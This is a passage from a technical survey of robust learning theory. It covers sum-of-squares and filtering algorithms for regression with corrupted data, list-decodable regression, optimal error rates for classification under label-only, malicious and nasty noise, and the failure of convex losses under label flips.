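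A pseudo-distribution of level ℓ assigns a number, called a pseudo-expectation, to every polynomial of degree at most ℓ in the unknowns. Like a true expectation, it is linear, it assigns 1 to the constant 1, and it never assigns a negative number to a square. But it may not come from any actual probabilities. Take three unknowns s₁, s₂ and s₃ that must each be 1 or −1. At level 2, a pseudo-distribution can give each of them mean 0 and each product of two of them mean −1/2. The pseudo-expectation of (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)² is then 3 − 3 = 0, which is impossible for real signs, because the sum of three odd numbers is never zero. Level 4 rules this out through the identity

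(s₁ + s₂ + s₃)² − 1 = ½(1 + s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃)²,

which holds whenever the squares of the signs equal 1. The pseudo-expectation of the right side cannot be negative, so that of (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)² must be at least 1.

More generally, any inequality with a sum-of-squares proof from the constraints also holds for pseudo-expectations, provided the level is high enough for the degree of the proof. Pseudo-distributions are useful because a semidefinite program can find them. Its unknowns are the pseudo-expectations of all products of up to ℓ variables, and the condition on squares means that a matrix of these numbers has no negative eigenvalue.

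Klivans and colleagues show that the bound on err(b) has a sum-of-squares proof of degree k. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality has such a proof, and so does its generalization, Hölder's inequality, which they need for larger k. They assume that the hypercontractive bound has one too. Their algorithm finds a level-k pseudo-distribution that satisfies the constraints and minimizes the pseudo-expectation of the loss raised to the power k/2, then returns β̂, the pseudo-expectation of b. A bound on the pseudo-expectation of err(b) still bounds err(β̂), because the square of a pseudo-expectation is at most the pseudo-expectation of the square.

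If the labels are bounded and ε is below a constant that depends on C, the algorithm guarantees, for k = 4,

err(β̂) ≤ (1 + O(√ε)) · opt + O(√ε) · √(E(y − ⟨β, x⟩)⁴) + ξ

with high probability. The term ξ shrinks as the sample grows, and the bound formally applies after cutting off predictions that lie outside the range of the labels. If the clean labels are exactly linear, the first two terms are zero and the error vanishes with more data, although the adversary controls a constant share of inputs and labels. With Gaussian noise, the excess error is of order σ²√ε, which is 0.1σ² at ε = 0.01. Bounds on higher moments replace √ε with ε^(1−2/k).

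Klivans and colleagues also stated a matching lower bound, that no algorithm can improve on √ε when k = 4, but their proof sketch contains a mistake. One of the inputs in the sketch equals ±δ^(−1/4) with a small probability δ proportional to ε and is otherwise close to zero. This input has a fourth moment of about 1 and a second moment of about √δ, so C must be about 1/δ. The lower bound therefore does not apply to distributions with a fixed C, and Bakshi and Prasad's algorithm, published two years later, improves on √ε.

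### What independent noise is worth

Bakshi and Prasad compare the coefficients instead of the losses. Near the minimum, the loss is flat, so a small error in the coefficients adds only its square to the loss. Their argument uses the fact that at the least-squares solution β, the residual is uncorrelated with every input:

E[⟨v, x⟩(y − ⟨β, x⟩)] = 0 for every direction v.

Let β₁ be the solution for the clean sample and β₂ the solution for the learner's guess at it. Each satisfies this condition on its own sample. The two samples agree except on a share of at most 2ε, so any difference between β₁ and β₂ must come from averages of ⟨v, x⟩ · r over that small share, where r is again a residual. Hölder's inequality bounds such an average by a multiple of

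ε^(1−1/k) · (E⟨v, x⟩^k r^k)^(1/k).

If the noise is independent of the inputs, the k-th moment of the product ⟨v, x⟩ · r splits into E⟨v, x⟩^k times E r^k, and k-th moment bounds apply to both factors. If the noise may depend on the inputs, large residuals may coincide with large inputs, and the k-th moment of the product can be very large. The moment of order k/2 is still bounded, but using it weakens the factor from ε^(1−1/k) to ε^(1−2/k). If the noise is also hypercontractive, squaring these factors gives an excess error of order ε^(2−2/k) · opt for independent noise and ε^(2−4/k) · opt for dependent noise.

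The table gives the excess error as a fraction of opt at ε = 0.01, leaving out constants, which grow with k.

| Bounded moments | Klivans and colleagues | Bakshi and Prasad, dependent noise | Bakshi and Prasad, independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 4 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| k = 8 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| General k | ε^(1−2/k) | ε^(2−4/k) | ε^(2−2/k) |

To get these rates from a semidefinite program, Bakshi and Prasad add their assumptions to it as constraints. The guessed sample must be hypercontractive, and b must satisfy the least-squares condition on it. Independence is harder to include because it is not a statement about polynomials. They replace it with a condition they call negatively correlated moments:

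E[⟨v, x⟩^r (y − ⟨β, x⟩)^r] ≤ O(1) · E⟨v, x⟩^r · E(y − ⟨β, x⟩)^r for every r up to k,

where r now stands for a power. Independent noise always satisfies it. Noise that grows with the size of the input can violate it, as when an instrument is less accurate for large readings. The clean sample satisfies a slightly relaxed version of the condition once n is large enough, so the program always has a solution.

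An example shows why dependent noise makes the unavoidable error larger. Let a single input x be uniform between −1 and 1 with probability 0.99 and ±3.16 otherwise. In the first case, the label always equals x. In the second, it equals x except at the extreme inputs, where it is 0. An adversary with ε = 0.01 can make the second case look like the first by corrupting only the labels of the extreme inputs. The best slopes are 1 and about 0.77, so any estimate has an excess error of at least about 0.006 in one of the two cases. Bakshi and Prasad use this construction, with extreme inputs of size ε^(−1/4), for their lower bound. The unavoidable error is proportional to ε while the fourth moment of the noise stays bounded, which matches the upper bound for k = 4 if we measure the noise by its fourth moment.

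For independent noise, they state a matching lower bound of order ε^(2−2/k), but its proof has the same weakness as the earlier one. The inputs in the construction need a C that grows as ε shrinks, so the proof does not settle whether ε^(2−2/k) is the best possible rate for a fixed C.

### Program size and sample size

These algorithms run in polynomial time for fixed k, but the polynomials are large. With 1,000 examples, a level-4 program has about 42 billion unknowns for the weights alone, one for each distinct product of up to four weights, unless it exploits special structure. The method also needs many examples, because the clean sample must be certifiably hypercontractive. Bakshi and Prasad cite a bound of about d^(k/2) examples for d inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 inputs, that is a million examples with k = 4 and a trillion with k = 8.

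Gaussian inputs have bounded moments of every order, so the learner can choose k. With k of order log(1/ε), Bakshi and Prasad get an error of order σε log(1/ε) in the coefficients, measured by the root-mean-square difference in predictions. But the exponents in the sample size and running time then grow with log(1/ε).

*Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, 2018) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that reaches the same accuracy without sum-of-squares programs when the inputs are Gaussian and the noise is independent and Gaussian. It starts with inputs whose covariance is the identity. The product y · x then has mean β, so the task becomes estimating a mean from corrupted data. To shift the mean by 1 in some direction, a share ε of the examples must lie about 1/ε away on average, which adds about 1/ε to the variance in that direction.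 The algorithm therefore finds the direction of largest variance and, if that variance is too high, removes the most extreme examples along it and repeats. Applying the same idea to the residuals makes the error proportional to σ instead of growing with the length of β. The algorithm needs about d/ε² examples, ignoring logarithms.

If the covariance is unknown, the learner can first estimate it from about d²/ε² unlabeled examples and then rescale the inputs. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this takes 10 billion examples, compared with 10 million when the covariance is known. With unlimited computation, d/ε² examples are enough whether or not the covariance is known. Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that fast algorithms need the extra examples. A statistical query (SQ) algorithm that reaches an error well below √ε, for noise with σ ≤ 1, needs either exponentially many queries or a precision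 that corresponds to about d² examples.

The proof hides the direction v of β by matching moments, as in the SQ bound for clean inputs, but here the adversary can also invent inputs. Suppose ε = 0.01 and the clean inputs with a certain label average 0.05 along v. To cancel this shift, the false inputs must average about −5, which adds about 0.25 to the mean square along v. A learner that knew the inputs have variance 1 in every direction could detect the excess. If the covariance is unknown, the clean inputs may have a variance of only 0.76 along v, which brings the total to exactly 1. In general, hiding a shift δ adds about δ²/ε to the mean square, which must stay below 1, so the adversary can hide shifts only up to about √ε. The construction matches the first three moments, and an SQ algorithm needs about d² examples to detect a difference in the fourth.

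*Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* (Anderson, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) closed the gap between sum-of-squares methods and this filtering method for Gaussian inputs. Its sum-of-squares estimator has an error of order ε log(1/ε) for σ = 1 and runs in polynomial time even when ε is small. The number of examples it requires is about d² divided by the square of the target error. The proof uses resilience, the property that removing any small share of a Gaussian sample hardly changes its averages. Other researchers had suspected that resilience has no low-degree sum-of-squares proof. Anderson and colleagues avoid this problem by applying resilience only to the subsets that the weights select.

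The estimator uses sum-of-squares because it must be private as well as robust. Under differential privacy, changing one person's record may change the probability of any outcome only slightly. A known technique converts robust sum-of-squares estimators into private ones, and it is unclear whether filtering can be adapted in the same way. The converted estimator is the first polynomial-time regression algorithm that satisfies pure differential privacy, the strictest form. Sufficiently private estimators are automatically robust to a small share of corruption, so the SQ evidence that d² examples are needed also applies to them.

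With fewer than d² examples, fast algorithms depend on the condition number κ, the ratio of the inputs' largest variance in any direction to their smallest. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* gives an algorithm for Gaussian inputs with error of order σ√(εκ), provided εκ is small. The algorithm alternates between fitting and removing outliers, and takes nearly linear time when κ and 1/ε are moderate. It needs about d/ε⁴ examples, which, ignoring constants and logarithms, is fewer than d²/ε² only if d is greater than 1/ε² (10,000 at ε = 0.01).

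The same paper extends the SQ bound to general κ. An error well below √(εκ) again requires a number of examples growing like d², but the bound also contains a factor that shrinks exponentially in 1/ε, so it is informative only if ε is at least of order 1/log d. It is therefore of little use for a corruption rate of 1% at realistic dimensions.

A second lower bound, for tests based on low-degree polynomials, has no such factor. It suggests that when εκ is large, fast algorithms need about dε²κ² or ε²d² examples, whichever is smaller, to do much better than always predicting zero. With d = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and κ = 100, both expressions equal a million, or 100 times d. When ε is small, ε²d² is far below d², and a recent method for estimating the covariance from corrupted data comes close to needing only ε²d² examples.

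Sum-of-squares relaxations can also be used to reweight data before minimizing a convex loss. *Robust Sparse Regression with Non-Isotropic Designs* (Liu and Novikov, 2024) considers two adversaries at once. An oblivious adversary may add errors of any size to most of the labels, and an adaptive one then replaces a share ε of the examples, inputs included. The algorithm uses a sum-of-squares relaxation to give suspicious inputs less weight and then minimizes a weighted Huber loss with an ℓ1 penalty. Suppose the input covariance has a bounded condition number, only s coefficients are nonzero, and a constant share of the labels has moderate noise. Then about s²/ε examples are enough for an error of order √ε, up to logarithmic factors. For Gaussian inputs, a more demanding version reaches ε^(3/4) with about s⁴/ε³ examples.

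### When the adversary controls more than half of the examples

In list-decodable regression, an adaptive adversary may control half of the data or more. The learner then cannot tell the true linear rule from a false one, but it can return a short list of candidates that includes one close to the true rule. *List-Decodable Linear Regression* (Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari, 2019) gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for any fixed fraction α of clean data and returns a list of length O(1/α). Raghavendra and Yau independently found a similar algorithm.

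Listing every linear function that fits αn of the examples would not work, because the adversary can make that list exponentially long in d. Even the shortest list that works can be long if the inputs take few values. Let the d inputs and the label of each example be independent random bits. For each i, the rule "the label equals the i-th input" is correct for about half of the examples, and the inputs of those examples are still random bits. Each of the d rules could therefore be the true one with α = 1/2, so the list must include a candidate for each.

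Karmalkar and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the clean inputs are anti-concentrated, which in the noiseless case means that for every direction v, the probability that ⟨v, x⟩ = 0 is below α. Suppose the learner can divide the examples into groups of at least αn, each fitted exactly by a linear function. There are at most 1/α groups, so one contains at least a fraction α of the clean examples. The group's function b agrees with the true β on these examples, so ⟨b − β, x⟩ = 0 for each of them, which anti-concentration allows only if b = β.

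Because the examples may not divide perfectly into groups, the algorithm looks for a pseudo-distribution over subsets of αn examples, each fit by some linear function, that uses all examples as evenly as possible. Some of its weight must then fall on the clean examples, and the algorithm computes the candidates from the parts of the pseudo-distribution that involve each example. The sum-of-squares proof also requires anti-concentration to be certifiable. Being close to zero is not a polynomial condition, so Karmalkar and colleagues approximate it with a polynomial. Standard Gaussian inputs satisfy the certifiable version, but random bits do not, so certifiable hypercontractivity is not enough.

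For Gaussian inputs with a bounded condition number and a fixed target accuracy, the running time is (d/α)^(O(1/α⁸)). At α = 1/3, 1/α⁸ is 6,561, so the algorithm is only of theoretical interest. Noise also increases the error more than before. The best candidate on the list has an error of up to about σ/α, and since β is scaled in the theorem to length at most 1, the guarantee is meaningful only when σ is much smaller than α.

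## The smallest achievable error with binary labels

Researchers now know the limits on accuracy for binary labels, including the constants, whereas for regression they know them only up to constant factors. The constants for binary labels depend on whether the learner must give one fixed answer for each input.

Suppose two candidate classifiers agree on every input except x\*, where one outputs +1 and the other −1. Let x\* have probability 2ε. The adversary flips half of the labels at x\*, which uses up its budget of ε. Whichever classifier is true, half of the labels at x\* are now +1 and half −1, so no number of samples can distinguish the two cases.

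At ε = 0.1, x\* makes up a fifth of all inputs. A classifier that always answers +1 on x\* makes no mistakes in one case and is wrong on 20% of inputs in the other. If the learner flips a fair coin on x\*, it is wrong on 10% of inputs in both cases. No other strategy has a smaller worst-case error, because answering +1 with probability q gives errors of 0.2(1 − q) and 0.2q, and the larger of these is at least 0.1.

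*PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) proved that a learner facing a nasty adversary cannot get its error below 2ε. With enough data, empirical risk minimization (ERM) gets arbitrarily close to this limit. But the limit applies only to learners that output a fixed classifier. In April 2026, Blanc proved that randomized hypotheses reach an error of ε + ξ for every class with a finite VC dimension V when the adversary can corrupt only labels.

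A randomized hypothesis gives each input a probability of the label +1 and answers +1 with that probability. Blanc compares this to weather forecasting, where a probability of rain is more useful than a yes or no. Randomizing only protects against the worse case. It adds no information about x\*, and if the two cases are equally likely, a fixed answer also has an average error of 10%.

### Error against the truth and against the corrupted labels

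All of these errors are measured against the true classifier c\*. The coin has no advantage when answers are compared with the corrupted labels instead. Half of the labels at x\* are +1, so any answer there, fixed or random, disagrees with half of them, which is 10% of the data at ε = 0.1. ERM is therefore already optimal by this measure, and the factor of two is easy to overlook because the measure is common in work on agnostic noise.

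An error of ε should be achievable because the corrupted labels are wrong only a fraction ε of the time. A learner that could reproduce them on new inputs, including their randomness at x\*, would have the same error. ERM replaces them with a single classifier from the class, which can double the error. The learner therefore needs a rule that is as accurate as the corrupted labels but simple enough to extend to new inputs.

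### A separate requirement for each candidate truth

Blanc finds such rules in three steps. The steps are clearest for malicious noise, where the adversary replaces a random share ε of the examples. The smallest achievable error for a fixed classifier is then ε/(1 − ε), or 0.111 at ε = 0.1. The two-classifier example gives this limit if x\* has probability 1/9. Honest examples of x\* then make up 10% of the data, and the adversary uses its 10% for examples of x\* with the opposite label.

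A coin flip halves the error in this example to 0.056. Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues proved in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (1999) that no learner can guarantee less than half the fixed-classifier error, but they could approach that limit only with more examples than there are possible inputs. With a number of examples proportional to V, they reached 6/7 of the fixed-classifier error, which is 0.095 here. They asked whether a sample of that size was enough for one half, and the question stayed open until Blanc's paper.

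The first step is to define how accurate a good hypothesis would have to be if a given candidate c were the truth. The required accuracy cannot be the same for every c because, as Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, if the class contains a classifier and its exact opposite, no hypothesis is close to both. The allowed error must instead depend on how much corruption c would imply. If c is the truth, every label that disagrees with c is false, so the allowed error is larger for candidates that contradict many labels.

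Let h be a randomized hypothesis, and let h̄(x) be its average answer at x, a number between −1 and 1. For malicious noise, the requirement for each candidate c is

(expected mistakes of h on the labels that agree with c) ≤ ½ · (number of labels that disagree with c).

If 100 of 1,000 examples are corrupted, at most 100 labels disagree with the true c\*. An h that meets the requirement for c\* therefore makes at most 50 expected mistakes on the 900 clean examples, an error of at most 0.056. Because c\* is unknown, the learner searches for an h that meets the requirement for every candidate.

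The requirement is equivalent to a loss that must not exceed zero:

ℓ(c, h̄) = average over the sample of c(x)y · (2 − h̄(x)y) − h̄(x)y.

An example whose label agrees with c contributes four times the probability that h gets it wrong, and an example whose label disagrees contributes −2. The loss is linear in h̄, so the loss of a mixture of hypotheses is the average of their losses, a fact the second step depends on.

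### The minimax lemma

It is not obvious that a single h can satisfy every requirement. We can treat the problem as a game in which the learner picks h and an opponent picks the candidate c with the largest loss. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that if both players may randomize, it makes no difference who moves first. So we can let the opponent first announce a probability distribution μ over candidates. The learner then needs only an h whose average loss under μ is at most zero, which is much easier because h can depend on μ.

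At each input, let t be the average of c(x) when c is drawn from μ. If candidates with 70% of the weight label x as +1, then t = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Let the hypothesis depend only on this vote, so that h̄(x) = g(t) for some function g. The average loss from one example with label y is then 2ty − g(t)(t + y). It is at most zero for both possible labels if

2t/(1 + t) ≤ g(t) ≤ 2t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.4, g must be at least 0.57, which means answering +1 with a probability of at least 79%. Copying the vote would mean answering +1 with probability 70%, which is not enough. When the vote is close, both bounds are near 2t, so h must double the lead, for example by turning a vote of 51% to 49% into about 52% to 48%.

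Taking the majority vote of seven classifiers drawn from μ amplifies a lead in this way. Near t = 0, it multiplies the lead by 35/16, slightly more than 2, whereas five classifiers give only 15/8. Blanc therefore uses the majority of seven with probability 16/19 and a single draw from μ otherwise, which makes this factor exactly 2. A 70% vote for +1 then produces the answer +1 with probability about 85%, which is within the permitted range.

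Using only seven classifiers also keeps the hypothesis simple. If the classifiers come from a class with VC dimension V, their majority votes form a class with VC dimension at most a constant multiple of V. On the order of V/ξ² examples are therefore enough to keep the error on new examples close to the error on clean training examples. With V = 100 and ξ = 0.01, that is about a million examples, ignoring constants.

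### Searching with an ERM oracle

The minimax lemma shows that a good hypothesis exists but doesn't give a way to find it. The third step uses an ERM oracle, which returns the classifier that best fits a given dataset. For a given h, the candidate with the largest loss is the one that best fits the sample when each example has weight 2 − h̄(x)y. The weight is 1 if h always gets the label right and 3 if h always gets it wrong. An ordinary oracle can approximately solve this weighted problem if the learner first resamples the data in proportion to the weights.

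The algorithm starts with all the weight of μ on one classifier. In each round it computes h from μ and calls the oracle to find the candidate with the largest loss. If that loss is at most ξ, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it moves a fraction 2/(k + 2) of the weight to this candidate, where k is the round number, starting at 1.

Suppose x\* appears 200 times in a sample of 1,000, with 100 labels of each sign. If the search starts from the classifier that answers +1 at x\*, h gets all 100 of the −1 labels there wrong. The limit is 50, so the other classifier has the largest loss. After the first move of weight, h answers +1 at x\* with probability 0.20. The next values are 0.80, 0.31 and 0.69, and the sequence approaches one half.

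Blanc proves that the search stops within O(1/ξ) rounds, each with a single oracle call. The proof uses a convex function of the weights for which moving weight to the worst candidate is exactly a step of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method of convex optimization. Known results on that algorithm then bound the number of rounds. This function differs from the loss, which need not be convex in the weights because g is a nonlinear function of the vote. The oracle can require a great deal of computation, even for halfspaces, as the next section explains.

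### Label-only corruption

When the adversary can corrupt only labels, the requirement is simpler. The hypothesis h must disagree with each candidate c no more often than the observed labels do. The true classifier disagrees with at most about a fraction ε of the labels, so h has an error of at most about ε. As a loss, this becomes

ℓ(c, h̄) = average over the sample of c(x) · (y − h̄(x)) ≤ 0.

The best response to a distribution μ over candidates is now to follow the majority completely, answering +1 whenever t is positive. This rule jumps from −1 to +1 at t = 0, but the search requires a function g without jumps. Blanc therefore approximates the rule by the majority vote of k classifiers drawn from μ, with k of order 1/ξ². For ξ = 0.01, k is on the order of 10,000 instead of seven.

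Most of the extra examples are needed because majorities of k classifiers have a VC dimension of about V/ξ², which means the learner needs about V/ξ⁴ examples, ignoring logarithms. The function g is also steeper near zero, by a factor of order 1/ξ, which raises the number of oracle calls to O(1/ξ²). With V = 100 and ξ = 0.01, V/ξ⁴ is 10 billion examples. A learner that accepts an error of (1 + a)ε + ξ needs only about V/(ξ(a + ξ)³). For a = 0.1 that is about 7.5 million examples, and at ε = 0.1 the guaranteed error rises only from 0.11 to 0.12.

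### The link to multiaccuracy

Researchers in algorithmic fairness already called predictors that satisfy the label-only requirement multiaccurate. A predictor h̄ is multiaccurate for a class if the average of c(x) · (y − h̄(x)) is at most a small number τ for every c in the class. The aim is to prevent bias against particular groups. If a function in the class can test whether an input belongs to a group, the average prediction in that group must be close to its average label. For τ = 0.02 and a group that makes up 10% of the population, the predicted share of positive labels in the group can be off by at most 10 percentage points.

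Blanc proves that the two properties are equivalent under agnostic noise, where the adversary commits to its corruption in advance. A predictor is multiaccurate with τ = 2ξ exactly when, for every candidate c, the predictor's randomized version disagrees with c at most ξ more often than the labels do. In the opening example, a predictor that is multiaccurate with τ = 0 must output a probability of one half at x\*. Existing algorithms for multiaccuracy, which were designed for other purposes, are therefore also optimal learners for agnostic noise.

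The fairness guarantee applies to the observed labels. If an adversary falsifies the labels of one group, a multiaccurate predictor reproduces the false average for that group. Its overall error on the true labels is still at most about ε, but the errors may all be in that group.

For malicious noise, the predictor must also be calibrated, meaning that among inputs it gives a 70% chance of +1, about 70% of the labels are +1. Such a predictor can replace the vote t, and applying a suitable g to it gives the optimal error. Blanc notes that this method needs more data and more oracle calls than searching for the hypothesis directly.

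### The optimal errors compared

The table gives the smallest error, measured against the true classifier, that a learner can guarantee with unlimited data. The numbers in parentheses are for ε = 0.1.

| Adversary | Fixed classifier | Randomized, input distribution unknown | Randomized, input distribution known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 2ε (0.2) | ε (0.1) | ε (0.1) |
| Malicious | ε/(1 − ε) (0.111) | ½ · ε/(1 − ε) (0.056) | ½ · ε/(1 − ε) (0.056) |
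| Nasty | 2ε (0.2) | 3ε/2 (0.15) | ε (0.1) |

Malicious noise allows a smaller error than label-only noise, even though it can corrupt inputs too. The malicious adversary overwrites randomly chosen examples, so it can add false labels at x\* but cannot choose to remove the honest ones there. Flipping a label at x\* removes an honest label and adds a false one. Label flips can therefore hide the correct label of an input whose probability is 0.2, while malicious noise can do so only for an input whose probability is 0.111.

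Knowing the input distribution helps only against nasty noise. In the two-classifier examples for the other adversaries, the inputs have the same distribution whichever classifier is true, so knowing that distribution doesn't help the learner.

### Where the factor 3/2 comes from

Against a nasty adversary, Blanc uses the same algorithm as for malicious noise. If the adversary corrupts 100 of 1,000 examples, the algorithm's hypothesis still makes at most 50 expected mistakes on the 900 clean examples that remain. But the adversary chose which 100 clean examples to remove, and the hypothesis may be wrong on all of them. The expected number of mistakes on the original clean sample can therefore reach 150 out of 1,000, an error of 3ε/2 for ε = 0.1.

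If the learner does not know the input distribution, an adversary can force this error for small ε. Suppose ε = 0.1, there are very many possible inputs, and any labelling of them could be the true one. Inputs A and B each have probability 0.1, and the others share the remaining 0.8 equally, so each of those is rare. The adversary replaces nearly all examples of B with wrongly labelled examples of A. It leaves just enough examples of B, with false labels, to make B look like any other rare input.

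The learner now sees A in about a fifth of the data, with labels of both signs equally often, and guessing at random on A adds 0.05 to the error. One other input, B, has a false label, but the learner can't tell which input that is, so it can do no better than trust the labels of all inputs other than A. Its mistake on B adds another 0.1. The total of 0.15 is the 3ε/2 in the table, less a correction of order 1/V.

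A learner who knows the input distribution would notice that B, which should make up a tenth of the data, has almost disappeared. It can then flip a coin at B too, which lowers the total error to 0.1. For each candidate c, Blanc's method for this setting works out how many examples the adversary must have changed if c is correct. For any set of inputs, it considers the share of examples that lie in the set or have labels that contradict c. In a clean sample from c, this share would be close to the probability of the set. Each corruption changes the number of such examples by at most one, so any excess over that probability is a lower bound on the share of corrupted examples. The learner looks for a hypothesis whose error against each c is no larger than the largest such bound for that c.

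The learner can use about V/ξ⁴ clean, unlabeled inputs instead of a full description of the input distribution. Blanc searches for the hypothesis by brute force, and the September 2026 paper by Klivans and colleagues replaced this with an efficient search based on an ERM oracle.

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* showed how to convert any learner with error τ under malicious noise into one with error about τ(1 − ε) + ε under nasty noise, when the input distribution is unknown. The factor 3/2 also implies that the added ε cannot be reduced, which had been unclear. If the added term were ε/2, for example, the optimal malicious-noise learner would have an error of only about ε under nasty noise, below the 3ε/2 that the adversary can force.

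### Why the learner must go outside the class

ERM attains the optimal error for fixed classifiers by returning a classifier from the original class. For randomized hypotheses, choosing at random among classifiers from the class is not always enough to attain the optimal error, as Blanc shows with a class of VC dimension 1.

Suppose there are ten equally likely inputs and ten classifiers, each of which labels a different input +1 and the other nine −1. With ε = 0.1, a label-only adversary can flip the single positive label, so every label in the data is −1 whichever classifier is true. Any mixture of the ten classifiers gives at least one of them a weight of at most 1/10. If that classifier is the true one, the mixture picks a different one at least 90% of the time. Any two classifiers disagree on two of the ten inputs, so the error is at least 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.18.

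Always answering −1 has an error of 0.1 in every case. This rule is not in the class, but it is the majority vote of any three different classifiers in the class, because each input gets at most one positive vote. Under malicious noise at the same rate, a similar construction forces an error of at least 0.1 on mixtures from the class, while the optimum is 0.056.

### Why no single learner is optimal for every kind of noise

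ERM is also the best method for fixed classifiers under all three kinds of noise. No randomized learner has this property. Suppose an input x makes up 15% of the data, and two thirds of its labels are +1. There are only two candidate classifiers, and they differ only at x. These data could have arisen in two ways:

- The true label is +1, and malicious noise at a rate of 5% added all the negative labels. The learner achieves the optimal error of 0.026 only if it answers +1 with a probability of at least 3/4.
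- The true label is −1, and a label-only adversary with a budget of 10% flipped two thirds of the labels at x. The learner keeps its error at or below 0.1 only if it answers +1 with a probability of at most 2/3.

A learner that knows neither the kind of noise nor its rate cannot satisfy both conditions. If it uses the malicious-noise algorithm, its error under label-only corruption is at most about 3ε/2, which is lower than the 2ε of a fixed classifier.

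### When a fixed classifier is enough

The 2ε limit for fixed classifiers depends on a single input appearing repeatedly. If x\* is replaced with a region of a million equally likely inputs with total probability 0.2, half of the observed labels in the region are still +1, and the true labels there are still either all +1 or all −1. The learner can flip a coin once for each input in the region and keep the result. This gives a fixed classifier whose error is close to 0.1 in both cases, because about half of its answers in the region are +1.

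Blanc shows that this works for any randomized hypothesis. If no input has probability above p, then with probability at least 1 − δ, fixing the coin flips in advance increases the error by at most the order of √(p · log(1/δ)). For p = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.002, ignoring constants. The learner doesn't have to store the coin flips, because a suitable function can compute them from a short random seed. In the opening example, x\* has probability 0.2 and there is only one coin to flip, so the fixed classifier still has an error of 0.2 in one of the two cases.

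Continuous inputs such as Gaussians almost never repeat, so a fixed classifier can reach an error of ε + ξ under label-only corruption. But in a disputed region, it may give two nearly identical inputs opposite labels purely by chance, a drawback that the error rate doesn't measure. The probabilities themselves are more useful to someone who wants to know where the data are ambiguous.

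## Efficient classifiers under adversarial label noise

Blanc's learners rely on an ERM oracle, which returns the classifier that best fits the sample. For halfspaces, finding this classifier is easy if some halfspace fits every label. A halfspace gives x the label sign(⟨w, x⟩ − t), so each example puts one linear inequality on w and t, and linear programming finds values that satisfy them all. Once some labels are false, there may be no such values, and the learner has to choose which inequalities to violate. Trying every possible labeling is feasible in the plane, where lines can label 1,000 points in about a million ways, but not in 20 dimensions, where halfspaces can label them in more than 10⁴¹ ways. Klivans and colleagues note in their September 2026 paper that finding the best halfspace is NP-hard in the worst case.

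### What the hardness results rule out

Accepting a slightly worse halfspace or returning some other kind of classifier does not help much with this problem if the inputs can have any distribution. Diakonikolas and Kane (2020) review the evidence in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*. Even finding a halfspace that predicts noticeably better than a coin flip is NP-hard. For learners that may output any classifier, Amit Daniely proved that no polynomial-time statistical query (SQ) algorithm can guarantee an error below 1/2 − 1/d^c, for some constant c > 0, even when the error of the best halfspace goes to zero as d grows.

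Gaussian inputs make the problem much easier. SQ algorithms still need time that grows like d to a power of 1/ξ to come within ξ of the best halfspace's error, but polynomial time is enough to come within a constant factor of it. Most papers in this section measure error against the observed labels. Error against the true classifier differs from this by at most ε, so the choice matters only when the constant in front of ε matters.

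### Random flips can defeat a convex loss

Practitioners usually replace the count of mistakes with a convex loss. Assume the boundary passes through the origin (t = 0), and let z = y⟨w, x⟩, which is positive when the classifier agrees with the label. Logistic regression minimizes the average of ln(1 + e^(−z)). AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers into a weighted vote, minimizes the average of e^(−z). In this case, x lists the weak classifiers' answers and w lists their weights.

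In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) restate their 2010 theorem about such losses. For every flip probability between 0 and 1/2, there is a distribution on three points that some halfspace classifies perfectly, with a margin, but minimizing the loss on randomly flipped labels gives a classifier with error 1/2 on the clean labels.

With a flip probability of 0.1, minimizing the logistic loss can fail on just three points. A quarter of the inputs are at (50, 0), a quarter at (1, 5) and half at (1, −1), and the true label is always +1. The vector w = (1, 0) classifies all of them correctly. With the flips, the logistic loss is smallest at w ≈ (0.049, 0.185), which gives (1, −1) a score of about −0.14 and so misclassifies half of the inputs. Adding mirror images with the label −1 would not change the result.

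The distant point (50, 0) causes the failure. A tenth of its labels are false, and their loss grows with 50 times the first weight, which keeps that weight small. The scores of the other two points then depend mostly on the second weight. Raising it by 1 adds 5 to the score of (1, 5) and subtracts only 1 from the score of (1, −1), so the minimizer misclassifies (1, −1) although that point is twice as common as (1, 5).

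This theorem covers only differentiable losses that fall to zero as z grows, but later authors often read more into it. *What killed the Convex Booster ?* (2022) collects such statements and quotes one as calling any method based on a convex surrogate ill-suited to random label noise. The theorem does not cover losses that become negative for correct answers, and one of these, described below under Massart noise, handles random flips if the learner knows the flip rate and the data have a margin. Other polynomial-time algorithms learn halfspaces from randomly flipped labels without a margin.

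A loss that tolerates random flips can still be a poor choice. If the length of w is limited, the "unhinged" loss 1 − z has the same minimizer with and without random flips, because the flips only rescale the average loss and shift it by a constant. The minimizer points along the average of y · x. In the three-point example, that average is (13.25, 0.75), which classifies every point correctly. But if the second and third points move to (1, 50) and (1, −2), the average becomes (13.25, 11.5), and the classifier is wrong on half of the inputs even when every label is clean. Long and Servedio use essentially this example.

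### Logistic regression when the inputs are well behaved

The three-point distributions are artificial. Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022), in *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, studied adversarial flips for inputs that are more evenly spread out. They call a distribution well behaved if its projection onto any plane has a density bounded below near the origin and above by a function that falls off quickly enough. They also assume light tails. Gaussians and other log-concave distributions satisfy these conditions once standardized.

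Earlier work had shown that the error of logistic regression in this case is at most of order √ε, up to logarithmic factors. Ji and colleagues proved that the error can be this large even with unlimited data.

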